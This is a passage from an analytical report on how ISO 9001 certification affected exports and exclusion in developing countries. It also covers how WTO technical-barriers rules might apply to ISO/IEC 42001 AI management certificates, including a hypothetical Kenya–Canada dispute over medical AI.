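Manufacturers that supplied parts and equipment to large European companies faced pressure to get ISO 9001 certificates. So did local suppliers of multinationals, such as those in Singapore that were asked for certificates in the early 1990s, and contractors to the many governments that required them. For products covered by some European directives, the pressure came partly from law.

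Even these buyers sometimes accepted alternatives to the certificate. In the 1990s, Motorola, Xerox and Hewlett-Packard used criteria based on ISO 9000 to approve suppliers themselves, and some multinationals proposed letting suppliers report on their own compliance. A supplier could do without the certificate if it had only one such customer, but if it had several, it had good reason to get certified anyway, because it could show the same certificate to all of them.

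The phrase doesn't fit fuel, judging by the figures for Algeria and Nigeria, and it doesn't seem to fit clothing either. Bangladesh had 38 certificates in 2001, when it was already selling large amounts of clothing to Europe. Clothing buyers can't have required ISO 9000 from most factories, though they may have checked them in other ways.

Demand from foreign buyers also doesn't explain certification well where firms sell mainly at home. Wholesale and retail trade is among the five sectors with the most ISO 9001 certificates in the 2024 survey, alongside metal products, electrical equipment, machinery and miscellaneous services, yet few shops need a certificate to sell abroad. The sector figures are incomplete, though. These five sectors total fewer than 100,000 certificates, probably because many records don't name a sector. Aid agencies have also encouraged certification. UNIDO's *The ISO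 Survey* describes the agency's help for small and medium-sized firms that want to implement ISO 9001, and these firms may get certified before any buyer asks.

The counts for low-income countries are ambiguous. Liberia's three certificates could mean that foreign buyers rarely asked Liberian firms for certification, or that buyers did ask and firms without it lost sales.

If ISO/IEC 42001 spread in the same way, the first firms to face pressure to get certified would be software exporters with large European or multinational customers, in countries such as India and perhaps Kenya. Their local suppliers would come next. A country with few such exporters might face little pressure for years, but the auditors it hoped to train would also have few paying clients.

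## Who gained from ISO certification and who was shut out

Economists have compared trade between countries and the performance of individual firms, and most of their studies find that ISO 9001 certification increases exports. One also suggests that countries with few certificates lose sales when the rest of the world certifies. China holds the most certificates and exports the most goods of any country, but that doesn't prove the certificates helped. Chinese firms might have exported just as much without them and paid for the audits out of the proceeds.

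### The gravity model

Economists who study trade between pairs of countries usually use the gravity model. By analogy with Newton's law, it predicts that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart:

exports from A to B = constant × (GDP of A × GDP of B) ÷ distance from A to B

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to include other influences on trade, such as certificates:

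ln(exports) = a + b₁ ln(GDP of A) + b₂ ln(GDP of B) − b₃ ln(distance) + c₁ ln(certificates in A) + c₂ ln(certificates in B) + other factors

Researchers then find the values of a, b and c that fit the trade data best. If c₁ is 0.1, for example, a country that doubles its certificates exports about 7 percent more.

A country with honest courts and good ports will probably have more ISO certificates and more exports, even if neither causes the other. Researchers partly solve this problem by tracking the same pairs of countries over time, but if a reform makes both exporting and certification easier, they can still wrongly conclude that one caused the other.

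### What a country gains from its own certificates

*The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI* (Clougherty and Grajek, 2006; journal version 2008) applied a model of this kind to 52 countries between 1995 and 2002. When a developing country doubled its certificates, its exports to a rich country rose by about 8 percent by one method and 4 percent by another. The lower figure is safer because it comes from comparing each year only with the year before, which reduces the risk of mistaking two long-term trends for cause and effect.

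Foreign investment also rose. When the number of certificates in a developing country doubled, the holdings there of investors from a given rich country grew by 8 to 11 percent. A certificate may help a foreign company decide which local firms to buy and which could supply a new factory.

Clougherty and Grajek found no consistent benefit from certificates in rich countries. They suggest that exporters there can already reach foreign customers through banks, trade associations and export agents. Developing countries have fewer of these go-betweens, so a certificate adds more, which fits the signalling argument. Clougherty and Grajek concluded that the spread of ISO 9000 might even reduce inequality between countries.

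### What happens when everyone else certifies

Six years later, they were less optimistic. Clougherty and Grajek (2012), in *International Standards and International Trade*, studied 91 countries, including many poorer ones, using data for 1995, 2000 and 2005. They counted certificates per million people and added one more term to the equation, c₃ × ln(certificates in A) × ln(certificates in B). This let them look for three separate effects:

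| Term | Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---:|
| c₁, exporting country's certificates | Signalling, and any improvement in the firms themselves | 0.11 |
| c₂, importing country's certificates | Clearer information about what buyers want, minus the cost of complying | 0.04 |
| c₃, certificates in both countries | A common language | 0.04 |

The estimates of c₁ and c₃ are statistically significant, but c₂ could easily be zero. "Common language" here means that two firms using ISO 9000 can describe their procedures to each other in the same terms.

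On these estimates alone, nearly every country gains. By 2005, every country in the sample had enough certificates for its exports to rise when more firms in the importing country were certified. Losses appear only when the estimates are adjusted for competition from other exporters. When more Dutch firms use ISO 9000, they find it easier to deal with Italian suppliers, most of whom know the standard, and they may buy less from Guatemala. After this adjustment, the effect of certification in the importing country depends mainly on how many certificates the exporting country has compared with the rest of the world.

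The table converts the results for some of the countries into changes in exports:

| Exporting country | Certificates per million people, 2005 | Its own certificates rise 10% | A customer country's certificates rise 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom | 757 | +0.7% | +1.2% |
| Malaysia | 222 | +0.5% | +0.4% |
| South Africa | 67 | +0.5% | +0.3% |
| China | 110 | +0.7% | −0.2% |
| India | 23 | +0.6% | −0.6% |
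| Guatemala | 2 | +0.5% | −1.4% |
| Bangladesh | 4 | +0.5% | −1.8% |

About half of the 91 countries lose exports when a typical customer country certifies, and all of them are developing or former communist countries. Total world trade still grows, but 22 of the 30 countries that gain most are European.

The paper does find that countries with few certificates face a barrier, but the evidence is indirect. Clougherty and Grajek attribute the barrier to the cost of complying with the standard, which they inferred from trade figures rather than measured. Those figures fit a simpler explanation just as well, that buyers switched to suppliers in countries with more certificates. The results for individual countries come from applying the same three estimates to each country's certificate count. Bangladesh's large loss in the table was therefore calculated from its low certificate count, not from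 an observed fall in exports. Its clothing factories were selling large amounts to Europe with hardly any certificates.

Exporting can also lead firms to certify, so Clougherty and Grajek used an instrumental variable, something that predicts certification but has no other connection to exports. They chose the number of certificates for ISO 14000, the family of environmental management standards, arguing that firms seek these mainly because of environmental policy at home. But some foreign buyers ask for environmental certificates too, which may give the instrument its own connection to exports and make the estimates too high.

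### Why both papers can be right

Both papers find that a country's own certificates raise its exports, but they differ on the effect of certificates in the countries it sells to. The 2006 paper estimated a single average effect for all the developing countries that sold to rich ones, and that average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gains for countries like Malaysia could have masked losses for countries like Guatemala. The paper also left out trade between developing countries and did not adjust for competing exporters.

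A country can therefore be right to certify its firms and still be worse off than if no country had done so. By the averages in the 2012 paper, Bangladesh would need about 39 percent more certificates of its own to make up for a 10 percent rise in a customer country's certificates. This supports part of the local-demand argument, because certificates seem to benefit the countries that get them. But it also supports the compulsion argument, because a country that ignores the standard becomes worse off as others adopt it.

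### Whether buyers trust the auditor

A certificate helps an exporter only if buyers trust the auditor. Pakistani surgical instrument makers had ISO certificates, but their multinational customers still checked the firms because nobody effectively supervised the local certification bodies. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch, 2018) cites this case from earlier research and examines whether recognised accreditation solves the problem.

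Blind and colleagues used a gravity model for 1999 to 2012 and noted when each country's accreditation body joined IAF's recognition arrangement. Suppose one developing country exports to another whose accreditation body has not joined. If the exporting country's body hasn't joined either, doubling its certificates increases its exports by about 19 percent. If it has joined, the increase is about 41 percent. The increase is smaller when both bodies have joined, for example about 28 percent if the importing country has 50 certificates per million people. They expected joint membership to help and can only guess why it doesn't.

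Doubling the number of certificates increased exports from developing to rich countries by at least 26 percent, but recognised accreditation made no statistically significant difference to these exports. Blind and colleagues suggest that companies in rich countries have the money and methods to check their suppliers themselves, while buyers in poorer countries rely more on the accreditation system.

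If AI certificates follow the same pattern, a recognised Kenyan accreditation service for ISO/IEC 42001 might help the Nairobi company more with a customer in Uganda than with the Dutch retailer. This would strengthen the case for building such services, although people who argue for them usually start with European buyers.

The direction of these effects is much better established than their size. The study counts only members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, as developed, so it groups Mexico and Turkey with the rich countries and Singapore with the poor ones. A country that sets up a trustworthy accreditation body has probably improved its customs service and courts as well, so some of the estimated effect of accreditation may come from those improvements. For exports from developing to rich countries, the estimated benefit of doubling certificates is also about six times the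 lower figure in the 2006 paper.

### Better firms certify more often

Comparisons between firms avoid some of these problems, but they can be seriously misleading if well-run firms are more likely both to get certified and to export. Suppose a country has 50 well-run firms, of which 60 percent export, and 50 badly run ones, of which 20 percent export, and that certification has no effect on exports. If 40 of the well-run firms and ten of the badly run ones get certified, 52 percent of certified firms will export, compared with 28 percent of uncertified ones. A researcher who compared the two groups might attribute the gap of 24 percentage points to certification and recommend it to every firm.

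*Entry into Export Markets and Quality Certifications* (Bangwayo-Skeete and Moore, 2015) uses survey data on 80,499 firms in 111 developing countries, which the World Bank collected between 2006 and 2013. About 20 percent of the firms had an ISO certificate and 16 percent exported. After the study accounted for differences in firm size, age, ownership, managers' experience and the country's income, a certificate was still associated with an increase in the chance of exporting from 10 percent to about 32 percent for a firm that would otherwise have a 10 percent chance.

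To deal with selection, Bangwayo-Skeete and Moore used having a website as an instrument for certification, reasoning that firms use websites to advertise their certificates. But a website also helps foreign customers find a firm, certified or not, so it has an obvious link to exports apart from certification. The result is better read as a careful description of which firms export than as an estimate of a certificate's effect.

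*Unlocking Global Markets* (Wadho and Chaudhry, 2025) estimates the effect of certification more convincingly, using data on 327 textile and clothing firms in Pakistan from 2013 to 2018. About 41 percent held an international certificate, most often for ISO 9000 but also for chemical safety or working conditions. The instrument is the share of certified firms among others in the same district that were not direct rivals. A manager can learn from a certified neighbour how to get a certificate, and the neighbour's certification may bring auditors to the area, but it shouldn't by itself win the manager's firm any foreign customers.

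With this method, certification raised the probability of exporting by 44 percentage points. Among firms that exported, it also multiplied foreign sales by about eleven, so a firm with exports of 10 million rupees would reach 109 million. (The paper's example gives 990 million, an arithmetic error.) Certified firms made a wider range of products and depended less on their main one, but their main products were no more complex than before. Certification seems to have helped them sell more kinds of cloth and clothing without moving them into more advanced industries.

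These effects are suspiciously large. If better firms certify more often, correcting for selection should usually make the estimated effect smaller. Here the correction raised the estimated effect on the probability of exporting from 27 percentage points to 44. Wadho and Chaudhry conclude that the simple comparison understated the effect. But being near the port of Karachi might give a district both more certified firms and more exporters, and they don't compare each district with itself over time. They also estimate that certification gives a firm about seven more sources of technical information, when the survey listed only eight. The instrument probably reflects some other advantage of certain districts.

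Matching each newly certified firm with a similar uncertified one gives a smaller figure. According to Wadho and Chaudhry, Javorcik and Sawada used this method in Slovenia and found that ISO 9000 raised exports by 142 percent. That effect is still large, and matching can't account for differences the data don't record, such as an ambitious new manager.

The World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, part of its 2025 report on standards, reviews 28 studies of firms that adopted standards. Of the six evaluations that looked at exports, four found an increase and two found no significant effect. All 12 that looked at sales found faster growth. Of the 16 that looked at profits, 13 found an increase, one found no significant effect and two found a fall. But about a third of the export evaluations used no econometric method, so they may not have accounted for selection at all.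 Journals also tend to publish studies that find an effect over those that don't.

Together, the firm studies make it likely that certification helps some firms in developing countries export. They don't show that an average uncertified firm would gain as much as the firms that chose to certify. A government that paid to certify every firm would spend much of the money on firms that had good reasons not to certify.

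### Small firms and those that did without

Bangwayo-Skeete and Moore list 12,523 exporting firms in the survey of 111 countries, and 56 percent of them had no ISO certificate. In Kenya, 207 of 340 exporters had none, while in China 78 percent were certified.

These numbers strongly suggest that ISO certificates did not become a general condition of selling abroad. Some uncertified exporters may have sold raw materials, or sold to neighbouring countries where buyers asked for less. The survey also doesn't show how many firms wanted to export but failed because they had no certificate. Still, in most of these countries, an uncertified firm clearly had some chance of exporting. Many certified firms didn't export at all. In China, 1,333 of the 1,652 certified firms in the survey sold nothing directly abroad, so any gains from certification came mostly from customers at home or from better management.

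Small firms were less likely to export than medium-sized ones, even after the study controlled for certification. If a medium-sized firm had a 10 percent chance of exporting, an otherwise identical small firm had about an 8 percent chance and a large one about 13 percent. The World Bank also finds that small firms are less likely to adopt standards, especially in poorer countries. It attributes this to fixed costs, scarce credit and a shortage of local testing, which can force firms to send samples abroad.

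In the World Bank's figures, certified firms in low- and middle-income countries have a larger sales advantage over uncertified ones than certified firms in rich countries do, yet fewer firms in the poorer countries certify. One explanation is that many firms there would profit from a certificate but can't raise the money for it. Another is that only the best firms there may be able to certify, and those would have outsold the others anyway. Loans or subsidies for small firms would help if the first explanation is right, but much less if the second is.

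### Small farmers and food standards

Exclusion matters most in farming, because so many poor people depend on it. An exporter who has to vouch for the pesticide records of 200 small farms may find it cheaper to run one large farm instead. The small farmers then lose their customer, but some may get paid work on the large farm.

Suppose 100 families each earn $400 a year from growing vegetables for export. The exporter replaces them with its own farm, which hires one worker from each of 60 of the families and pays each worker $700 a year. The families' total income from the trade rises from $40,000 to $42,000, but 40 families now earn nothing from it. A study would find that all 100 families had lost their export sales if it counted only small farms, but would find a small improvement if it measured only total income. Researchers need to follow the same families over time and record their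 wages as well as their crops.

Small coffee producers in Colombia could stay in the market. The World Bank describes a study of farmers who supplied Nespresso and had to meet its requirements for quality, yields, the environment and worker protection. The farmers invested an extra $297 per hectare and spent $0.11 more to produce each kilogram. They earned about $2.60 per kilogram, and their gross earnings were 10 percent higher than those of farmers outside the programme.

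If the whole 10 percent came from a better price, a farmer would keep about 13 cents more per kilogram after the extra running costs. It would take around 2,350 kilograms per hectare to earn back the investment. A farmer with savings or a loan could wait that long, but one without either might never join. The farmers who joined may also have had better land, so the comparison is subject to selection bias.

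Food standards can also exclude whole countries. A 2000 study by Henson and colleagues, cited by Clougherty and Grajek, found that standards were the biggest barrier to developing countries' food exports to the EU. But those were mostly legal rules on food safety, which a farmer can't avoid by finding a less demanding buyer. Kenya's plan to make its own farm code mandatory would have created a similar problem for smallholders.

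People who kept or found jobs in certified firms may have gained. All three evaluations of wages in the World Bank's review found that wages rose after firms adopted standards. These findings don't cover farmers or workers who lost their income when a buyer went elsewhere.

### Where the $425,000 figure comes from

The World Bank estimates that certification costs up to $425,000 (54.8 million Kenyan shillings) per firm in developing countries, according to *World Bank warns limited role in global standards holding back developing nations*, a report by the Kenyan news outlet Eastleigh Voice. That would be far more than most Kenyan companies could afford.

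The newspaper's figure comes from the World Bank, which writes in the summary opening its chapter on the economy that obtaining certification can cost up to $425,000, including testing and related investments. In the opening pages of the full report, the Bank attributes the amount to "compliance and certification". But in the chapter itself, it takes the figure from a study of technical regulations in foreign markets and gives it as an average, not a maximum.

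Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson published that study in 2005. They used a World Bank survey of firms in 16 developing countries to estimate what it cost to meet the product standards of major importing countries. The fixed cost averaged about $425,000 per firm, or 4.7 percent of value added (a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials and services). At that ratio, a typical firm in the survey probably had value added of around $9 million a year, making it far larger than the Nairobi company.

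Meeting a product standard can require new machinery, a redesigned product and repeated laboratory tests. It can also make each unit more expensive to produce. Maskus and colleagues found that a 1 percent increase in compliance investment raised variable production costs by 0.06 to 0.13 percent. These costs are separate from the price of a management system certificate.

The World Bank collected much lower prices for ISO 14001, the main environmental management standard. They range from $700 to $5,000 in Ethiopia, including implementation, and from about $3,000 to $11,500 in Germany. Most of these prices come from companies that sell certification or advice, so they probably leave out much of the staff time. Academic papers repeat higher estimates. Clougherty and Grajek cite $50,000 to $250,000 for implementing ISO 9000, and Blind and colleagues cite $10,000 to $1 million for an audit, depending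 on the organisation's size and complexity.

These ranges are too wide to give a single typical cost, but $425,000 is a poor guide for a small firm. The 30-person Kenyan software firm in the earlier AI cost example would pay about a tenth of that over three years. A government that believed the $425,000 went on certificates might subsidise audits, when most of the exporters in the original survey probably needed help paying for equipment and testing.

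### What should carry over to software and AI services

The signalling effect should carry over because it depends on what buyers can't see, and they can't see much of how a software company works. Clougherty and Grajek cite research by Terlaak and King, who found that ISO certification helped facilities grow when buyers could choose among several suppliers whose qualities were intangible. Both conditions apply to the Dutch retailer, although it can try the software before it buys.

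Having fewer certificates than competitors would probably be a disadvantage under AI standards too, because buyers can switch suppliers, and they can switch software suppliers without moving a factory or a shipping route. If Indian software companies got ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and Kenyan ones didn't, Kenyan companies could lose customers even if no buyer formally required a certificate.

There is less reason to expect a common-language effect soon, because it depends on many firms in both countries using the standard. A retailer that buys one AI tool may have no AI management system of its own. The Dutch purchasing department might ask for the certificate without knowing what a statement of applicability is.

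None of these percentages should be applied to ISO/IEC 42001. The gravity studies use a UN database that mainly records trade in goods, and they measure the effects of a standard that tens or hundreds of thousands of firms had already adopted. A country that doubles its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from two to four can't expect its exports to grow by 4 percent. The survey of 111 countries included some information technology firms, but it grouped them with hotels, builders and wholesalers and estimated one effect of certification for all industries, so it has no separate estimate for software.

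European product rules also supported ISO 9000, and some of the trade that economists attribute to the certificate may be due to those rules. A software exporter that certifies only because a customer asks for it would not get that part of the benefit.

The costs will also differ. A software company doesn't need new machinery to meet ISO/IEC 42001, so the $425,000 estimate mostly doesn't apply to it. Certification could therefore be easier for a small software company than meeting a product standard is for a small factory. But if buyers also start demanding independent tests of the AI system itself, the company will face the same problem as a food exporter with no laboratory nearby. Testing an AI system in Swahili may be harder to arrange abroad than testing food for pesticides.

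## What world trade rules say about international standards

European law gave ISO 9001 certificates some of their commercial value, and governments could do the same for ISO/IEC 42001 by writing it into their own rules. If those rules cover products, they must comply with the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), the WTO treaty on product regulations, standards and conformity assessment. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1995, the same day as the WTO, according to the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014). It replaced a code that only 32 governments had signed, according to UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*. It now binds all 166 WTO members.

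The trade lawyers Marceau and Trachtman discuss how WTO agreements bring in norms from outside the WTO. For example, the WTO doesn't write ISO standards, but the TBT Agreement gives governments a legal reason to use them.

### The duty to use international standards

Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that needs a technical regulation has to use any relevant international standard "as a basis" for it, including one that is nearly finished. It can use just the relevant parts, and it can depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for its aims, for instance because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem. The duty applies only if a country such as Kenya decides that it needs a rule on AI, which the Agreement doesn't require.

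Article 2.5 gives countries a reason to follow international standards closely. If a technical regulation is in accordance with a relevant international standard and serves one of the legitimate aims listed in Article 2.2, WTO judges presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. Those aims include national security, preventing deception, and protecting health, safety or the environment. Another country can still try to prove that the regulation is an unnecessary obstacle.

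This presumption requires a closer match to an international standard than Article 2.4 does, according to a WTO panel in a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). A government that took only its definitions from an ISO standard might satisfy Article 2.4 without earning the presumption.

The Agreement's Code of Good Practice sets similar rules for the bodies that write voluntary standards. Governments must ensure that their central standards bodies follow the Code and take reasonable measures to get local and non-governmental bodies to follow it too. Du comments on these duties article by article in *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. The Code requires standards bodies to start from international standards where they can, to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones, and to allow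 at least 60 days for comments on a draft. They should also help write international standards as far as their resources allow.

Kenya's standards bureau based its AI code partly on ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 5339, an international guide to AI applications, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Kenya* (2024).

### How Peru won the sardine case

In EC–Sardines, Peru used an international standard to change European law. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for canned *Sardina pilchardus*, a species caught mainly around Europe. Peru cans *Sardinops sagax*, a related Pacific fish. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, let sellers call such fish "sardines" if they added a country, region or species to the name. Peru complained to the WTO in 2001 and won in 2002, first before a panel and then, on appeal, before the Appellate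 Body.

The Appellate Body first found that the European rule was a technical regulation, because it applied to an identifiable product, laid down that product's characteristics and was mandatory. It found the Codex standard relevant because it covered the same canned fish. It also found that Europe hadn't based its rule on the standard, since the rule contradicted the standard.

Europe could still have won by showing that the standard didn't suit its aims. It argued that European consumers understood "sardines" to mean only the European species, so the Codex names would mislead them. The Appellate Body accepted that protecting consumers was a legitimate aim, but the evidence didn't show that consumers across Europe used the word so narrowly. A name such as "Pacific sardines" would also make clear that the fish was different. In 2003 the two sides settled, and Europe allowed the Peruvian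 fish to be sold as sardines under a label that included its scientific name.

Europe had also objected that Codex hadn't adopted the standard by consensus. The Appellate Body replied that the Agreement doesn't require consensus. A government can therefore be required to use a standard that it voted against or had no experts to help write.

The ruling on the burden of proof is more helpful to developing countries that regulate. The panel had asked Europe to prove that the Codex standard was unsuitable. The Appellate Body reversed this and required Peru to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate, which Peru did. If a rich country challenged a Kenyan AI rule for departing from an ISO standard, it would have to prove that the ISO standard met Kenya's aims. But Kenya would have the same burden if it challenged another country's rule.

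### Which standards count as international

The TBT Agreement does not list international standards bodies. In November 2000, the WTO's TBT Committee, which oversees the agreement, adopted six principles for writing international standards. Locks (2023) summarised them in a WTO presentation to the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology.

| Principle | What it asks of a standards body |
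|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish its plans and proposals, and leave enough time for comments |
| Openness | Let every WTO member take part at every stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no country, region or supplier, and use procedures that seek consensus |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory needs, markets and scientific developments in various countries, without harming competition or innovation |
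| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Look for practical ways to help developing countries take part |

The development dimension goes further than openness. In adopting it, WTO members accepted that a process isn't open or impartial if developing countries can't take part in practice. They suggested technical assistance as a remedy but set no minimum level of participation and no penalty.

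Openness was decisive in US–Tuna II, a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels. The United States denied the label to tuna caught by encircling dolphins with nets, as Mexican boats did. Mexico relied on a different definition from a regional dolphin conservation treaty to which both countries belonged, under which tuna was dolphin-safe if no dolphins died or were seriously injured during the catch. In 2011 a panel accepted this definition as an international standard, although it didn't think it would achieve the American aims.

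In 2012 the Appellate Body decided that the treaty's standard wasn't an international standard. Countries could join the treaty only by invitation, and existing members had to approve each invitation by consensus. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The Appellate Body would have accepted that if the invitation "occurred automatically" once a country expressed interest, but Mexico couldn't prove that it did. Mexico still won at that stage on a separate discrimination claim, but the Appellate Body accepted a revised American measure in 2018.

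The tuna ruling also gave the six principles more legal weight. In the sardine case, the panel had treated them as a statement of policy. Ten years later, the Appellate Body treated them as an agreement WTO members had made after the treaty, which judges can use to interpret it.

ISO and IEC would probably pass the openness test, because standards bodies from any WTO member can join, though many do not take part in the AI work. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC would probably fail it, since only European countries can be full members. If the EU based its AI rules on European standards that contradicted ISO's, other countries could therefore try the argument Peru used.

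A developing country might also use the development dimension against ISO, arguing that a standard isn't international if poor countries couldn't afford to help write it. It would probably lose, because the Appellate Body examined whether countries could join the dolphin treaty, not whether they could afford to attend meetings. Winning could also hurt developing countries, because they could no longer cite ISO standards against richer ones.

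In the tuna case, the Appellate Body also treated the dolphin-safe labelling scheme as a technical regulation, even though companies could legally sell tuna in the United States without the label. It did so because nobody could make any other claim about dolphin safety. By the same reasoning, a government that let only certified firms describe their products as "trustworthy AI" might be making a technical regulation, even if uncertified firms could still sell their products.

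### Whether the rules reach AI

The TBT Agreement covers goods. Software installed in an X-ray machine is part of a good, but a hospital that uses the same software through a website may be buying a service. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, WTO members have mostly avoided the question of whether software is a good or a service. When governments notify the WTO of a new rule, they must state which products it covers. The EU listed its AI Act under information technology, and Kenya listed its AI code under electrical machinery.

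Medical software is an easier case. The European Commission's (2025) proposal to reform the EU's medical device rules includes software in its definition of a device. The WTO notification shows that the EU sent the reform to the TBT Committee, so the EU evidently accepts that rules for such software can fall under the Agreement.

If AI is a service, the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services applies instead, but it is much weaker on standards and contains no general duty to use them. When judging some licensing and technical requirements, the WTO only has to take account of international standards that the government already applies. Even this applies only in sectors that the government has promised to open to foreign suppliers. Only 20 percent of WTO members have made full commitments in the services that use AI most, and 23 percent have made partial ones, according to the WTO's *World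 Trade Report 2025* (2025). If the Nairobi company sells its complaint-sorting software as an online subscription, it probably falls under these weaker rules.

ISO/IEC 42001 creates a further difficulty because it applies to organisations, while the TBT Agreement defines technical regulations and standards in terms of products and their "related processes and production methods". In a 2014 dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient link between a process and the characteristics of the product, but declined to say exactly which processes qualify. A rule on how a company tests its diagnostic software probably has that link. The link is less clear for a rule that top management must adopt an AI policy.

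A more recent panel, in a dispute between Malaysia and the EU over palm oil, took a broader view and decided that qualifying as "renewable" could be a characteristic of a fuel. A government could argue by analogy that "safely managed" is a characteristic of an AI system. The panel also counted certification and auditing as conformity assessment. These findings support the argument that a certificate requirement falls under the Agreement, but they don't settle it. If the link between ISO/IEC 42001 and the product is too weak, governments have no duty to use the standard and gain no presumption by following it.

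The Agreement binds governments, so it largely does not cover the Dutch retailer's demand for a certificate, however ISO/IEC 42001 is classified. da Fonseca Azevedo reports that WTO members disagree about whether the Agreement covers private standards. Some consider them outside its scope, while others worry that they are stricter and less transparent than public ones.

Food exporters have already tried to get the WTO to deal with private standards. In 2005, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines complained to the WTO's food safety committee that British supermarkets were requiring its banana growers to meet EurepGAP, the farm standard now called GLOBALG.A.P. The committee spent years discussing private standards and failed to agree even on a definition.

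Article 1.4 of the Agreement separately exempts the specifications that government bodies set for their own purchases. A government could leave the sale of AI unregulated and still require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in every public tender. The WTO's agreement on government purchasing also favours international standards, but most developing countries haven't joined it.

### A certificate for imported medical AI

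Suppose a 30-person Kenyan firm makes software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and sells it installed on portable scanners. Suppose Canada then bans imports of medical AI whose maker lacks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A WTO panel might disagree with parts of the analysis below.

If Canadian makers don't need the certificate, Canada has a serious problem under Article 2.1, which requires it to treat imported products no worse than similar domestic ones. Suppose it therefore extends the rule to all medical AI sold in Canada.

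Kenya would next have to show that the TBT Agreement applies. The scanner is clearly a good, so the dispute would be about the certificate. Kenya could argue that the risk assessments and tests behind it affect how well the software finds tuberculosis. Canada could reply that the certificate describes the firm and doesn't state the software's accuracy. If Canada won on this point, the WTO's general rules against discrimination would still apply to the scanners, but Kenya would lose every argument based on the articles below.

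Under Article 2.2, Canada can't restrict trade more than necessary to protect patients. In the earlier cost example, the firm would spend $42,550 on certification over three years. Suppose an accuracy test on Canadian X-rays would cost $15,000. Kenya could argue that the test is cheaper and reveals more about whether the software misses tuberculosis. Canada would answer that the test covers only one version of the software, while a management system also covers updates and failures after the sale. The panel would have to judge whether the test protects patients as well as the certificate.

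If ISO/IEC 42001 counts as a relevant standard under Article 2.4, Canada has used it, so Kenya can't argue, as Peru did, that the international standard wasn't used. Kenya would have a better case if Canada had written its own management rules and they contradicted ISO's.

Canada might be able to claim the Article 2.5 presumption for its requirement that firms manage AI in line with ISO/IEC 42001, but not for its requirement that they get certified. Protecting health is one of the listed aims, and Canada has followed the standard closely. But the standard doesn't require certification, and the presumption covers technical regulations, not conformity assessment.

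Under Article 2.7, if Kenya had its own law on medical AI, Canada would have to give "positive consideration" to accepting it as equivalent to Canada's own rules. Canada could still refuse if it wasn't satisfied that Kenya's law met Canadian aims.

Under Article 5, Canada's checks must be no stricter than it needs to be adequately confident that products comply. Article 5.4 also requires Canada to base its checks on relevant international guides, which here would include ISO/IEC 42006. That standard's starting figure for this firm is 11.5 audit days. If Canada demanded 25 days from every firm, it would have to explain why the international method was inappropriate. Kenya could also ask Canada to accept the firm's own declaration that its product complies. Speakers at a TBT Committee session in March 2026 recommended such declarations for lower-risk products, but software that can miss tuberculosis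 is not low-risk.

**Would Canada accept a Kenyan auditor under Article 6?** Canada must accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", provided it is satisfied that they are as reliable as its own. It must take accreditation into account as a sign that the auditor is competent. If Canada accepted Kenyan audits, the firm could pay about $4,800 over three years instead of the $28,750 a European certification body would charge, at the prices in the earlier example. If Kenya has no accredited AI auditor, though, there would be no Kenyan audit results for Canada to accept under Article 6.

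Under Article 11, a developing country such as Kenya can ask another country for help with setting up standards bodies and conformity assessment bodies, and with taking part in international standards work. The country asked must give advice and technical assistance. Kenya could also ask what its firms must do to get into Canada's certification system. But the two governments have to agree on the terms, and the Agreement sets no budget or deadline, so Canada could offer to train ten auditors or only to hold a two-day workshop.

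Article 12.3 requires Canada to take account of developing countries' needs when it writes the rule. This duty has proved weak, since Indonesia and Mexico both brought claims under it against the United States and lost. Article 12.4 gives developing countries more freedom in their own rules, but it doesn't exempt their exporters from other countries' rules, so the Kenyan firm can't use it in Canada.

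Kenya could at least ask for time to comply. Article 2.12 requires governments to leave a reasonable interval between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it, so that exporters, especially those in developing countries, can adapt. In a dispute over clove cigarettes, Indonesia successfully argued that the United States should normally have allowed at least six months. But six months may not be enough for a firm to get its first certificate if it has no written procedures and no auditor nearby.

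Kenya's most promising arguments would therefore be that a test would protect patients just as well as a certificate would, and that Canada should accept a competent Kenyan auditor. Kenya could make both arguments without disputing Canada's right to choose ISO/IEC 42001 as the starting point.

### AI in the TBT Committee

Governments usually discuss such complaints long before anyone starts a formal dispute. A government must notify the WTO of a draft regulation that may significantly affect trade if no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from one. Other members can then comment, and exporters get some warning. A government that copies an ISO standard exactly may have no duty to notify, though the TBT Committee encourages it to do so.

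Few notifications explicitly mention AI. The WTO gives three examples, from China, the EU and Kenya. Da Fonseca Azevedo looked at the wider category of digital products, including drones, connected devices and medical software. She estimated that by July 2024 members had notified about 500 measures on these products and raised trade concerns about 51 measures or issues in the same field. She sorted the search results by hand, so these figures are approximate.

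The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act on 11 November 2021. In March 2022, China raised a specific trade concern, a formal complaint in committee that doesn't start a legal case. It thought the definition of an AI system was too broad, and it objected to letting authorities see source code. The EU replied that a broad definition would work better for new technology, and that authorities would need to give reasons before seeing the code. In November 2022 and in 2023, China also asked about conformity assessment and the size of penalties. The final Act still gives authorities access to source code in some circumstances.

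China received detailed answers, but da Fonseca Azevedo finds that the Committee's discussions of AI tend to be superficial, and that governments settle many concerns in private without publishing the outcome. Small countries can't learn much from these unpublished settlements.

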